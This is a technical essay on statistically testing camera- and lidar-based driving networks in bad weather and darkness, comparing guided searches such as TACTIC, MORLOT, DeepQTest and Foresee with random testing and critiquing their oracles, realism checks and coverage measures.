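The wait for the first failure depends only on the total p, but the work of removing failures depends on how that total divides into separate regions. Suppose that a random test hits a certain region with probability q, and that developers repair the whole region once a test has hit it. After t tests, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, the average remaining chance of failure is

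q(1 − q)^t.

Random tests almost certainly find a large failure region, and a very small one adds little risk if they miss it. For a region with probability q, the average risk remaining after t tests is greatest when q is about 1/t, and even then it is only about 0.37/t. After 10,000 tests, a single region therefore leaves an average risk of at most 0.000037. But 1,000 separate regions, each with probability 1/10,000, together leave an average risk of 0.037, so about one condition in 27 still causes a failure.

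Phil Koopman bases his heavy-tail argument on this difference. A distribution of hazards has a heavy tail if it includes so many very rare hazards that together they make up much of the risk. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first three rows below come from the slides. The other rows are calculated from those three, assuming a billion miles of testing and that engineers fix every hazard the first time they see it.

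| | Moderately rare hazards | Very rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with a given hazard | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between encounters with any hazard | 1 million | 1 million |
| Hazards found in a billion miles | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Miles between encounters after the repairs | probably no hazards left | about 1.01 million |

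With the very rare hazards, engineers make about ten times as many repairs, but the car is only 1 percent safer. They would need about 69 billion miles of driving to halve the risk. The two cases look the same at first because each produces a surprise every million miles or so. Engineers can tell them apart by checking whether surprises recur. If nearly every surprise is still new after hundreds of them, most of the hazards have not been found.

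Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving vehicles until they fail and fixing each failure. He wants vehicles to also detect when they meet something unfamiliar. The table assumes that repairs always work, but he adds in his later essay that they may not, because retraining a network on a hazard does not always correct its behaviour.

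It is less certain whether real hazards follow this pattern, and Koopman's own slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There is a precedent in ordinary software. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* cites a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these hardly improves reliability, so a method that finds many bugs may improve safety less than one that finds a few bugs that often cause failures.

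The argument seems stronger for driving in general than for weather. Koopman's essay gives the example of a person touching the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but if the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Such combinations have no obvious end, whereas weather varies along a limited number of scales, and training on one dense fog probably helps with slightly thinner fog. Still, Koopman also mentions a road that is damp after rain, which may fall between the dry and wet roads in the training data. A failure there would be hard to anticipate, even though the condition is not extreme.

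### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng disagree with the emphasis on the tail, arguing that the shape of the distribution is not essential. They say the main difficulty is that dangerous events are rare in a space with a vast number of variables, so most of the available data contain very little information about them. They call this the "curse of rarity." The two positions mostly concern different questions, since rarity determines how long it takes to find a given hazard, while the shape of the distribution determines how much risk is left after engineers have fixed the hazards they found.

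Rarity makes both testing and training harder. If one sample in a million is useful and the network learns from batches of 1,000, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain nothing useful. The network still adjusts its parameters after each one, and these adjustments add to the noise described earlier.

Liu and Feng's early version also considers the ratio of signal to noise, which makes the problem look worse. Let ρ be the share of useful samples, g their average contribution to the gradient and σ² the variance of a single sample's contribution. If the contributions of all the other samples cancel out on average, the mean gradient is ρg, and the ratio for one sample is

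(ρg)² / σ².

If g and σ stay the same as the useful events become rarer, this ratio falls with the square of ρ. When the events are ten times as rare, an equally clear gradient therefore takes about a hundred times as much data, whereas a tester estimating p needs only about ten times as many tests. The published article says that the variance can grow "exponentially" with rarity, but this is less drastic than it sounds because the article defines rarity as −log₁₀ ρ. Going from one event in a thousand to one in ten thousand is a single step on that scale, and it raises the minimum ratio between the two variances tenfold.

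One remedy is to train only on the rare events, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough. A network learning to avoid crashes also needs near misses, so that it can compare actions that prevented a crash with actions that didn't.

An algorithm that searches for failures has a similar problem if its only feedback is whether each test passed. After 10,000 passes in a row, it has no information about whether more fog or a lower sun would bring it closer to a failure. It needs a score that varies among passing tests, such as how many degrees the steering angle moved when the weather changed.

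## Guided search through a learned space of weather and light

TACTIC, Li and colleagues' method, has such a score. Earlier tools looked for single images that cause errors. DeepXplore (2017) alters images until several driving networks disagree about them, and DeepTest favours alterations that activate more of a network's neurons. DeepRoad (2018) replaced hand-made alterations with an image-generating network, but it produces only one rainy version of each scene, so testers can't use it to compare different kinds of rain. TACTIC applies each candidate kind of rain to a whole set of scenes and keeps the kind that scores highest.

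### Learning the space from footage

For each environmental type, the tester trains a separate MUNIT network on one set of images from the original driving scenes and another from footage of the new weather. The two sets don't have to show the same streets. For each set, MUNIT has an encoder that turns an image into a content code and a style code, and a decoder that turns a pair of these codes back into an image.

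Huang and colleagues train these networks towards several goals at once. The decoder has to rebuild an image from its own codes. It also has to combine the content of a sunny street with a random rainy style so that another network, the discriminator, can't distinguish the result from real rainy footage. Finally, the encoder has to recover the codes used to generate an image from the image itself, which discourages the decoder from ignoring the style code. When Huang and colleagues removed this last goal for the style code, many of the generated images were almost identical.

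After training, the tester makes a test image with

x′ = G(c, s),

where c is the content code of the original scene, s is a style vector and G is the decoder for the new weather. Keeping s fixed puts all 5,614 Udacity scenes under one condition.

Huang and colleagues used a short style code of eight numbers for every dataset. Their style encoder averages over the whole image, which discards position, and their decoder uses the code to rescale and shift its internal features across the whole image. Such a code suits overall darkness or greyness, but it is not obvious how it could record that a puddle lies in the left lane. The decoder has to place puddles according to the content of each scene, so two scenes with the same style code may not have exactly the same weather.

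### The score and the search

The fitness function gives each style vector s the score

F(s) = Fc(s) + Fd(s) / (Fd(s) + 1).

Fd measures how much the weather changes the steering. If f(x) is the steering angle for scene x, and g(x, s) is the same scene in style s, then

Fd(s) = average of |f(x) − f(g(x, s))| over all the scenes.

Li and colleagues added the other part, Fc, because they expected a search for errors alone to keep finding the same type of error. Fc rests on neuron coverage, a family of measures of how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests has exercised. Li and colleagues used two versions. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into 1,000 sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The other, neuron boundary coverage, counts how often the tests push a neuron above or below that range. In either version,

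Fc(s) = (regions that s reaches for the first time) / (regions that no earlier test has reached).

Suppose 2,000 regions remain, and a style vector changes the steering by 9 degrees on average and reaches 200 of them. Its score is 200/2,000 + 9/10 = 1.0. Another style vector changes the steering by 19 degrees but reaches only 100 regions, so its score is 100/2,000 + 19/20, which is also 1.0. The search ranks them equally, although one disturbs the steering more than twice as much as the other. The steering part can never exceed 1, so once the steering is far off, the ranking depends largely on coverage. These results depend on the unit of angle, which the formula does not specify. In radians, the second style vector would score higher, at about 0.30 to 0.24.

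A higher average also does not always mean more errors. A style that moves the steering by 9 degrees in every scene has a higher Fd than one that moves it by 31 degrees in a fifth of the scenes and not at all in the rest, but only the second produces errors at a bound of 10 degrees.

The search itself is a (1+1) evolution strategy, so called because one parent competes with one mutant:

1. Draw a style vector at random and score it on all the scenes.
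2. Change it at random to make a mutant, and score that too.
3. Keep whichever has the higher score.
4. Stop when 100 iterations in a row have brought no improvement, and record the survivor as a critical condition.
5. Start again from a new random style vector, until there are four critical conditions.

Li and colleagues chose four conditions because adding more hardly increased coverage. Each search took about 15 hours and had to score at least 101 style vectors, which required generating more than 567,000 images.

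### What the search found

Li and colleagues tested three open-source steering networks (Dave-orig, Dave-dropout and Chauffeur) in five types of weather and light. They ran TACTIC ten times for each combination of network, condition and version of coverage. At 15 hours each, the 1,200 searches would take one machine about two years.

They compared TACTIC with random sampling and random search. Random sampling draws four style vectors and keeps all four. Random search uses the same fitness function as TACTIC but draws each candidate afresh instead of mutating the best one so far. The table gives the average number of errors Dave-orig made among 22,456 images, with TACTIC guided by neuron boundary coverage.

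| Weather type | Error bound | Random sampling | Random search | TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 10° | 2,971 | 15,833 | 18,675 |
| Night | 30° | 25.5 | 384 | 8,628 |
| Sunshine | 10° | 1,301 | 1,451 | 2,630 |
| Sunshine | 30° | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.7 |
| Rain | 10° | 1,485 | 3,634 | 9,795 |
| Rain | 30° | 0.1 | 3.8 | 1,934 |
| Snow in daytime | 10° | 3,605 | 9,730 | 13,451 |
| Snow in daytime | 30° | 10.6 | 20.0 | 845 |
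| Snow at night | 10° | 7,323 | 19,342 | 20,879 |
| Snow at night | 30° | 750 | 9,955 | 14,561 |

At night, the share of images with an error above 10 degrees rose from 13 percent under random sampling to 83 percent under TACTIC. The share with an error above 30 degrees rose from 0.1 percent to 38 percent. Li and colleagues report consistent results for the other two networks.

TACTIC also found more errors than DeepRoad. When each method used one condition at a time, producing 5,614 images, TACTIC averaged 4,885 errors above 10 degrees at night, compared with 613 for DeepRoad. Above 30 degrees, the counts were about 2,663 and 33.

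The comparisons with random sampling and DeepRoad are not quite fair tests of guidance. Random sampling tried four style vectors per run and kept them all, while TACTIC scored at least 404 and kept the best. DeepRoad could not choose a style. Random search is the better control because it also tries many candidates and selects the best by the same score.

### Mild and severe conditions

At night, random search found 85 percent as many errors above 10 degrees as TACTIC did, but only about 4 percent as many above 30 degrees. This suggests that conditions which disturb the steering mildly are easy to find, while those which disturb it severely are not.

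A condition is critical if errors occur in more than a fifth of the scenes, and the totals also limit how many of each method's forty conditions could be critical. With a bound of 10 degrees, at least 26 of random search's forty night conditions were critical. With a bound of 30 degrees, at most three were, compared with at least ten of TACTIC's forty. So the learned space contains severe night conditions, but picking the best of many random draws usually misses them.

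How rare they are is harder to say, because Li and colleagues never measured p. They also do not state how many draws random search was given. They do say that everything except the search algorithm stayed the same. If that includes the stopping rule, each random search made at least 101 draws, and about half of them stopped within 165. (The nth random draw has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so improvements soon become infrequent.)

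If random search always selected a severe condition when it drew one, at most three successes in forty searches, each with at least 101 draws, would put a rough upper limit of 0.2 percent on the failure fraction, at 95 percent confidence. But random search would probably pass over some severe conditions it drew. The error counts imply that the conditions it selected changed the steering by at least 9.4 degrees on average. A condition that changed the steering by 31 degrees in a fifth of the scenes and had no effect in the rest would average only 6.2 degrees, so it would probably not be selected. The limit therefore covers only severe conditions with a large average effect across all scenes, and there could be many others that are severe in only some scenes.

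The other weather types don't all follow the pattern. On snowy nights, random search averaged 9,955 errors above 30 degrees, and at least 13 of its forty conditions were critical at that bound, so severe conditions are fairly easy to find there. In sunshine, TACTIC produced only 227 errors above 30 degrees across its forty conditions, far too few for even one condition to count as critical. Either sunshine has no critical conditions at that bound or forty searches failed to find them. The conjecture fits night, and probably rain and daytime snow, better than it fits snowy nights or sunshine.

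TACTIC's 22-fold lead at night suggests that the score rises fairly steadily towards the severe conditions, at least along some routes. If severe conditions were isolated from one another, mutation would do little better than fresh draws.

### Outside the range of real weather

Another possible reason for that lead is that TACTIC can reach conditions that random search almost never samples, because a chain of mutations can move away from the fixed distribution that random search draws from.

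Huang and colleagues draw each of a style's eight numbers from a standard Gaussian. A typical style lies about 2.7 units from the origin, and 99.9 percent lie within 5.1. The decoder is trained on these random styles and on the style codes of real images, which should follow the same distribution if training goes well. It isn't trained on styles much further from the origin.

TACTIC's fitness function does not penalise distance from the origin, and the published algorithm has no step that keeps mutants within range. If each mutation added a standard Gaussian step to every number in the style vector, and the search accepted ten mutations with no preferred direction, the vector would end up about 9.4 units from the origin. Fewer than one random draw in a trillion would fall that far out. Li and colleagues do not give the size of their mutations, so the real searches may have stayed much closer.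 Anyone with the final style vectors could check by measuring their lengths.

If the severe night conditions lie far from the center of the style space, failures make up an even smaller fraction of MUNIT's own distribution than the counts suggest. But this would be an unhelpful way for the conjecture to be true, because styles that far out may not correspond to any weather.

Neuron boundary coverage may push the search in the same direction, because it rewards neuron outputs outside the range produced by the training data. At night, TACTIC's four conditions reached 35.9 percent of these outer regions, compared with 3.2 percent for random sampling. Extreme weather or a badly distorted image could produce such outputs.

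Li and colleagues checked realism with a survey of 34 people, 12 from industry and 22 students. The participants saw 80 pairs of images, each with one real and one generated image, and chose the more realistic one. TACTIC, DeepRoad, DeepTest and the driving simulator PreScan each supplied 20 of the generated images. People could not tell the generated image from the real one in 44 percent of TACTIC's pairs and 41 percent of DeepRoad's. They judged the real image more realistic in 94 percent of DeepTest's pairs and 86 percent of PreScan's.

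This is good evidence that MUNIT's images look better than hand-made rain, but much weaker evidence about the severe conditions. The twenty images cover five weather types, or about four per type, while each run of TACTIC generates 22,456 final images per type. The participants also judged only how the images looked, and a convincing image can still have a misplaced lane marking.

A later attempt to use TACTIC shows more clearly that unrealistic generated images can be mistaken for failures of the network. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, applied it to 220 street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset filmed mainly in German cities. They tested a network that labels every pixel and scored it by the overlap between the pixels it labelled as cars and the true ones. The median overlap was 80 to 90 percent in sunshine,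 at night and in snow at night, and the images for those conditions looked realistic. It was 10 percent in rain and daytime snow, but those images were unrealistic and had no observable cars, so the low scores are not good evidence that the network fails in such weather.

Some caution applies to this result too. Attaoui and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and if they reused MUNIT networks trained on Udacity's scenes, the move to German streets may have caused some of the damage. Their overall figures also conflict with their breakdown by weather, because 95 percent of TACTIC's images can't have had an overlap of at least 69 percent if no image in two of the five weather types exceeded 36 percent. The overall figures presumably leave out most of the ruined images.

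DESIGNATE, Attaoui and colleagues' own method, includes a safeguard that TACTIC lacks. It searches over the position and direction of a simulated car, then uses an image network to make the simulator's scene look real. If the network under test does much worse on the realistic version than on the plain simulator image, DESIGNATE discards the scene on the assumption that the image network has spoiled it. Attaoui and colleagues set the limit for this drop in performance by looking through 1,000 randomly generated pairs of images. The check is crude and could discard some genuine failures, but without something like it, a search that rewards errors will tend to select the images that the image network has damaged most.

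### When a change in steering is not an error

The steering rule assumes that a driver would steer in about the same way in any weather. This seems reasonable for darkness, since the road bends just as much at night. It is harder to assume for snow, which can hide the lane markings. A sensible driver may then follow the wheel tracks of other cars, even where these run slightly to one side of the lane. The driver may also slow down, which the steering networks in these experiments cannot do. If the snow hides the road completely, the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the right angle, and driving at all is more of a mistake than the choice of steering angle.

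Errors above 30 degrees are more convincing than those above 10, because the wider bound allows for small, sensible steering adjustments. The sunshine results support this. Turning daylight scenes into sunny ones should hardly affect the steering, yet random sunny styles produced errors above 10 degrees in 5.8 percent of images. Some of these errors may reflect real sensitivity to glare or shadow, but some probably come from the translation itself. Fewer than five of the 22,456 images produced errors above 30 degrees. Translation alone, at least with ordinary styles, therefore can't explain the thousands of large errors that TACTIC found at night.

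Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a similar rule against simulated crashes. They used an image generator to add snow to camera recordings from the Udacity driving simulator. If the steering network's output changed by more than a set margin, they counted this as a warning of a crash. The rule correctly warned of 141 of 196 crashes, or 72 percent. It also gave false alarms in 72 of 480 cases without a crash, so about a third of all warnings were false.

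So inconsistent steering does help predict danger, but the share of warnings that are false depends heavily on how common crashes are in the test. The study compares its snow rule with figures for DeepRoad, used there as a crash predictor, from a test with 3,901 crash-free cases. DeepRoad's warnings were right only 15 percent of the time, against 66 percent for the snow rule. But with that many crash-free cases and the same false-alarm rate, the snow rule would have produced about 585 false alarms, and only 19 percent of its warnings would have been right.

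This matters for the conjecture because a rule that wrongly flags conditions as critical at a fixed rate makes real failures hardest to count when they are rare. If one condition in a thousand is critical and the rule wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, a tester who samples at random will collect about ten false critical conditions for every true one. The measured failure fraction would be about 1.1 percent, when the true one is 0.1 percent.

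### Coverage and kinds of error

Li and colleagues included coverage so that TACTIC would find different kinds of error. They reasoned that higher coverage leads to more diverse behaviour, citing earlier work that includes *DeepXplore*. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, adding neuron coverage to the search did make the resulting images more diverse. But *DeepXplore* measured diversity by L1 distance, which adds up the differences between images, and two images can differ greatly while causing the same mistake.

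Later evidence is less favourable to coverage measures. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) examined five networks on four image datasets. They grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault. Coverage measures, including both that TACTIC uses, did not correlate with the number of faults that a set of test images revealed or with the diversity of the images. A measure called geometric diversity did better. It describes each image by a list of visual features and calculates the volume that the lists span, so near-duplicates add almost nothing to it.

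Aghababaeyan and colleagues used natural images, and they note that earlier studies did find a link between coverage and errors for adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. TACTIC's images fall somewhere between the two, because they are meant to look natural but are selected by a search for causing errors. Coverage might therefore work somewhat better for TACTIC than it did for Aghababaeyan and colleagues, though perhaps only to the extent that TACTIC's images are unnatural.

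Li and colleagues' own results give little reason to trust coverage as a guide to errors. In daytime snow, DeepRoad reached slightly higher coverage than a single TACTIC condition on both measures, yet it produced about a third as many errors above 10 degrees (1,250 against 3,708). In rain, the two methods covered nearly the same share of the 1,000-section ranges, 40.2 and 40.7 percent, but TACTIC found six times as many errors. Li and colleagues also present TACTIC's higher coverage as evidence that it detects more diverse errors, but they did not sort the errors into kinds, and the argument is close to circular because coverage is part of the score that TACTIC maximises.

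Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, likewise argue that coverage can't be equated with diversity. They mainly criticize a newer measure whose value can fall when a tester adds tests. One proposed fix is to ignore any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, by up to about 10 percent in their experiments. The measures in TACTIC avoid this problem because a region stays covered once a test has reached it. However, the fitness of an individual condition still depends on order. A style vector counts only the regions that earlier searches haven't covered, so the same vector can have a lower fitness in the fourth search than in the first. A tester therefore can't use the fitness of a given night as a fixed measure of how critical that night is.

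For a study of rarity, it would be simpler to drop coverage and score each condition by the share of scenes with errors, perhaps using the average steering change to guide the search at first. Testers who want failures that differ from one another could then compare the conditions directly. Attaoui and colleagues compare scenes in a similar way, rewarding images whose visual features differ from those of the images already found. By that measure, TACTIC's images were hardly more varied than the 220 originals, which suggests changing the weather alone adds limited variety.

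### Older networks and newer image generators

All three steering networks date from 2016. The Dave networks follow the DAVE-2 design, which computes a steering angle directly from a camera image and has nine layers in the version that Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique describe. Many larger driving systems instead divide the work into stages. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) supply data to separate modules for perception, planning and control. Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves and light, respectively, so darkness affects them much less than cameras. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the failure region in a modern vehicle from Dave-orig's 83 percent error rate at night, which was measured under conditions chosen to make it fail.

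Researchers still use such networks because they are small, public and quick to run. That makes them useful for comparing search methods, but critical conditions may be rarer in systems that engineers have spent years repairing than in TACTIC's experiments. Guided search might also work less well on those systems, since repairs could remove the large, smooth regions of failure first and leave small, irregular ones.

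Image generation has changed more. Many researchers now use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. A tester can often describe the desired weather in words instead of training a new network on hours of footage. *A Digital Twin Framework* used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to add its snow. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) compares three ways of using diffusion models to change driving scenes. The paper excludes any change that would alter the correct driving action, leaving 52 kinds of change in six categories. This screening deals with part of the snow problem before testing starts. The paper also sorts the changes by how unfamiliar they are, using another network's errors in reconstructing the images. TACTIC could use a similar check to see whether its worst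 nights still resemble real ones.

Diffusion models can also be used with a simulator. The pipeline in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) records the movements of cars and pedestrians in CARLA and replays them in fog, in rain and at night. A diffusion model then makes the images more realistic and adds snow, which CARLA can't produce. In such a pipeline, the simulator has a record of where the road and the cars are, so a tester doesn't have to assume the original steering angle is correct. The diffusion model could still move or erase something, as the missing cars in Cityscapes show, but the tester can check the image against that record.

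The newer generators would make this kind of search slower. Efficient Domain Augmentation used 30 denoising steps for each image, and a single TACTIC search needs more than half a million images. At one second per image, that search would take six and a half days instead of 15 hours, so a tester would first have to score each condition on a small sample of scenes. Diffusion models may also be least reliable in the rare conditions where driving systems are conjectured to fail. In their review of 91 studies, Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common limitations. A combination of weather that is rare on the road is probably rare in the generator's training images as well, so a driving error in that weather could come from either the generator or the driving system.

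Describing weather in words also makes the failure fraction harder to define. MUNIT at least has a distribution of styles, whereas a list of 52 named changes has no distribution to sample from. If four of the changes were critical, the tester could report a failure fraction of 7.7 percent, but splitting "fog" into light, moderate and dense fog would change that figure even if the driving system stayed the same.

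## Guided search against random testing in simulators

If critical conditions are very rare, random testing should find almost none of them, and a well-guided search should find far more. TACTIC clearly beat its random baselines at night, but it tested steering networks on still images. Other researchers have compared guided and random testing on complete driving systems in simulators and found a much smaller difference between the two.

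Guided search can outperform random testing by a larger factor when failures are rarer. If a share p of random tests fail, a perfect search, in which every test fails, finds 1/p times as many failures in the same number of tests. This maximum advantage is 10,000 when p is 0.0001 and 5 when p is 0.2. A very large advantage is therefore good evidence that random tests seldom fail. A small advantage could mean that failures are common or that the search is poorly guided, and the number of failures that random testing finds helps to show which.

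### Changing the weather during a drive

TACTIC tests a driving system's steering angles without using them to move a car. In a closed-loop simulation, the system's commands move a simulated car, and the simulator calculates what the sensors receive from the new position. A slight steering error in fog leaves the car off-centre, which changes the next image and may make the next error worse, or the car may recover and the error does no harm.

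The weather can also change during a drive. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, explain that testers usually keep the weather fixed because the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the length of the drive. Their tool, MORLOT, chooses one of 17 actions at each step, so ten steps allow about two trillion sequences.

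MORLOT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. At each step it receives 19 numbers that describe the tested car, a car in front, a pedestrian, the fog, the rain and the height of the sun. It then makes one small change, such as slightly thicker fog, a lower sun or a little more throttle for the car in front. The reward depends on how close the tested car is to breaking a requirement. For a collision, with d as the distance between the two objects,

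reward = 1/d while d is above zero, and 1,000,000 once they collide.

The tested car has six requirements: it must keep its lane, avoid the car in front, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, finish on time and obey traffic rules. For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

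Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The constant α sets how fast the estimates change, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MORLOT picks its next action from the table for whichever unbroken requirement gave the highest reward at the previous step.

### The MORLOT replication

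Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT was significantly better than random search, by a large margin. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found no such advantage. Both studies tested TransFuser, a neural network that combines camera and lidar data, in CARLA on a straight route, a left turn and a right turn. In the replication, each method had 20 four-hour runs on each route. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

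| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, collision sensors on | Random testing, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The two versions of random testing differ only in how the software detects violations. The original code has a setting for this, which its documentation did not mention at first. By default, random testing counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. The alternative setting counts every collision that the simulator's sensors report. Giamattei and colleagues found that in most collisions the distance came close to zero without reaching it, so random testing missed them under the default setting. MORLOT counted them because its code sets the distance to zero whenever a sensor reports a collision.

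Random testing recorded no collisions with the car in front on any route when it detected them from distances only, but it averaged 9.2 per run on the left turn alone when the sensors were on. The results for MORLOT and for distance-only random testing match those of the original study, so MORLOT's original advantage came from the oracle (the method of detecting collisions) and not from its search.

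MORLOT had also learned very little. Its table has a separate row for each exact combination of 19 decimal numbers, and the same combination hardly ever recurs, so it kept reaching states it had no estimates for. After breaking the easy requirements, it usually tried to cause collisions with fixed objects, because just driving near them earns a high reward. None of its runs produced such a collision, so the rest of the time was wasted.

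Because the guidance was so weak, the tie between guided search and random testing is poor evidence about how rare failures are. The random testing results are more useful evidence, since five to fifteen violations in four hours mean that a tester hardly needed guidance to find failures in these tests.

Giamattei and colleagues then built a tester that targets only collisions with the car in front. It replaces the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network, which can apply what it has learned in one state to similar states. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, and its first collision on the straight route came about an hour earlier. It did worse than random testing on the left turn.

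The failures had little to do with weather. On every route, the car in front stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, often after hitting a roadside obstacle, and TransFuser ran into it. Only four of the 17 actions affect that car's throttle or steering, so most of a random tester's actions change the weather or what the pedestrian does. Random testing still caused many of these crashes. Some may have happened in fog or darkness, but nothing in Giamattei and colleagues' analysis suggests that either condition was necessary.

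### Real weather from San Francisco

In *DeepQTest*, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) replayed San Francisco weather records for a rainy day, a rainy night, a clear day and a clear night instead of letting the tester control the weather. A deep Q-network changed the traffic. They tested Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator.

DeepQTest was compared with a random tester and a greedy one, which tries every available action from the same moment and keeps the one with the best immediate score. Each tester completed 320 drives, 20 for each combination of four roads and four types of weather. The best version of DeepQTest rewards situations in which little time remains before a collision. The chance that one of its drives has more collisions than one of the random tester's, counting a tie as half, is 0.784. Against the greedy tester, the chance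 is 0.834.

These statistics also show roughly how often the other testers caused a crash. DeepQTest ends a drive at the first collision, so each drive has either one collision or none, and 256 of its 320 drives (80 percent) had one. If the other testers' drives ended in the same way, with collision rates p₁ for DeepQTest and p₂ for its rival, the reported statistic A is

A = 1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2.

This gives a collision rate of about 23 percent for random testing and 13 percent for the greedy tester. DeepQTest therefore beat random testing by a factor of about 3.4, where a perfect tester would have beaten it by 4.3. That is a strong result for the guidance, but collisions were not rare in this test, since they occurred in nearly a quarter of random drives.

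DeepQTest also had the advantage of prior training. Lu and colleagues trained each version for 40,000 steps before the comparison began. At three seconds a step, this is about 33 hours of simulated driving that random testing doesn't need.

Crashes were not more common in rain. DeepQTest caused 62 in 80 drives on the rainy day and 61 on the rainy night, compared with 67 on the clear day and 66 on the clear night. Lu and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of weather, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effect of weather. Difficult traffic was evidently enough to make Apollo crash even on the clear day.

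Lu and colleagues also ran DeepCollision, an earlier tester that could itself change the weather. It caused 307 collisions on the same roads, but 271 (88 percent) broke at least one of the team's rules for realistic tests. One rule limits the change in fog to 10 percentage points an hour, and another keeps newly added cars at least eight metres from other objects. The published counts don't separate unrealistic weather from unrealistic traffic. Even so, a search that fully controls the car's surroundings may find most of its failures in situations that a real car would never meet.

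Anyone who wants to repeat these experiments will have trouble, because LGSVL has had no maintenance since early 2022.

### Sampling cloud, rain, light and traffic

*ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) makes the comparison closest to the conjecture about weather. It tested Learning By Cheating, a camera-based driving system that had scored 100 percent on CARLA's original benchmark. Each test lasted 30 to 60 seconds and had its own settings for cloudiness, rain, time of day and traffic density. The system failed a test if the car crashed, broke a traffic rule or did not finish the route.

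Ramakrishna and colleagues compared random sampling with a neighbourhood search, which also starts at random but tries similar conditions whenever a test goes badly. They ran 100 tests with each method in each of two simulated towns.

| Town | Method | Failed tests | Tests with collisions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3 | Random sampling | 17% | 9% | 325 minutes |
| Town 3 | Neighbourhood search | 27% | 13% | 384 minutes |
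| Town 5 | Random sampling | 13% | 7% | 140 minutes |
| Town 5 | Neighbourhood search | 21% | 10% | 176 minutes |

The neighbourhood search found about 60 percent more failures per test, but its tests took longer, so its advantage per hour was only about 30 percent. With 100 tests per method, the difference in either town alone could easily be due to chance, but the combined results from both towns make a real advantage more likely.

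The system failed in 30 of 200 randomly sampled tests, or 15 percent. This is a direct estimate of how often it fails if every combination of settings counts equally, and the rate is not small. But it is not the failure fraction p for weather, because traffic and location also varied. One car hit a pillar in a tunnel with no rain, and many other failures involved traffic lights and stop signs.

The neighbourhood search's failures were mostly in heavy rain and at dusk, which Ramakrishna and colleagues take as a sign of what causes them. That is plausible for a system that relies on cameras, but a method that tests more conditions near each failure will produce clusters of failures even if the first one had another cause. A tester could check by replaying each failed drive in clear weather with the same traffic. If the car still crashes, the weather was not necessary for the failure.

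The choice of oracle changed the results here as well. On the same 100 random tests in Town 5, TransFuser failed 23 times and Learning By Cheating 13 times. Most of the difference came from TransFuser running out of time, but TransFuser had significantly fewer collisions.

### Near misses in more recent systems

More recently, Naziri and Stocco's *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) tested TransFuser and InterFuser, another high-scoring CARLA system that combines cameras and lidar. Their tool, Foresee, starts with drives that ended without a failure. It looks for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path, then replays the ten seconds around each one with a small change to the nearest vehicle, such as a different steering angle. The random baseline makes the same kinds of change at random moments.

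For InterFuser, Foresee caused about 94 collisions in 1,116 short tests, compared with 33 for the random baseline. For TransFuser, it caused 28 in 695 tests, compared with 21 for the baseline, a difference that Naziri and Stocco describe as very small relative to the variation between runs. The baseline's collision rate was about 3 percent on both systems. Foresee's larger advantage on InterFuser therefore came from near misses predicting crashes better for that system.

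Naziri and Stocco also tested every second of InterFuser's drives, which took 66.5 hours and produced about 233 collisions. Foresee found 40 percent as many in 6.4 hours. Foresee is more efficient, but a tester who relied on it would miss most of the failures that these small changes can cause.

Unlike most such studies, Naziri and Stocco's includes a run that changes only the weather, replaying the risky moments with the same traffic under heavy cloud, rain and fog on a wet road. The two systems had 46 collisions in 776 tests, about 6 percent. Some of these collisions may be due to chance rather than the weather, because the same simulated drive can end differently when repeated, and the study reports no matching repeats in clear weather.

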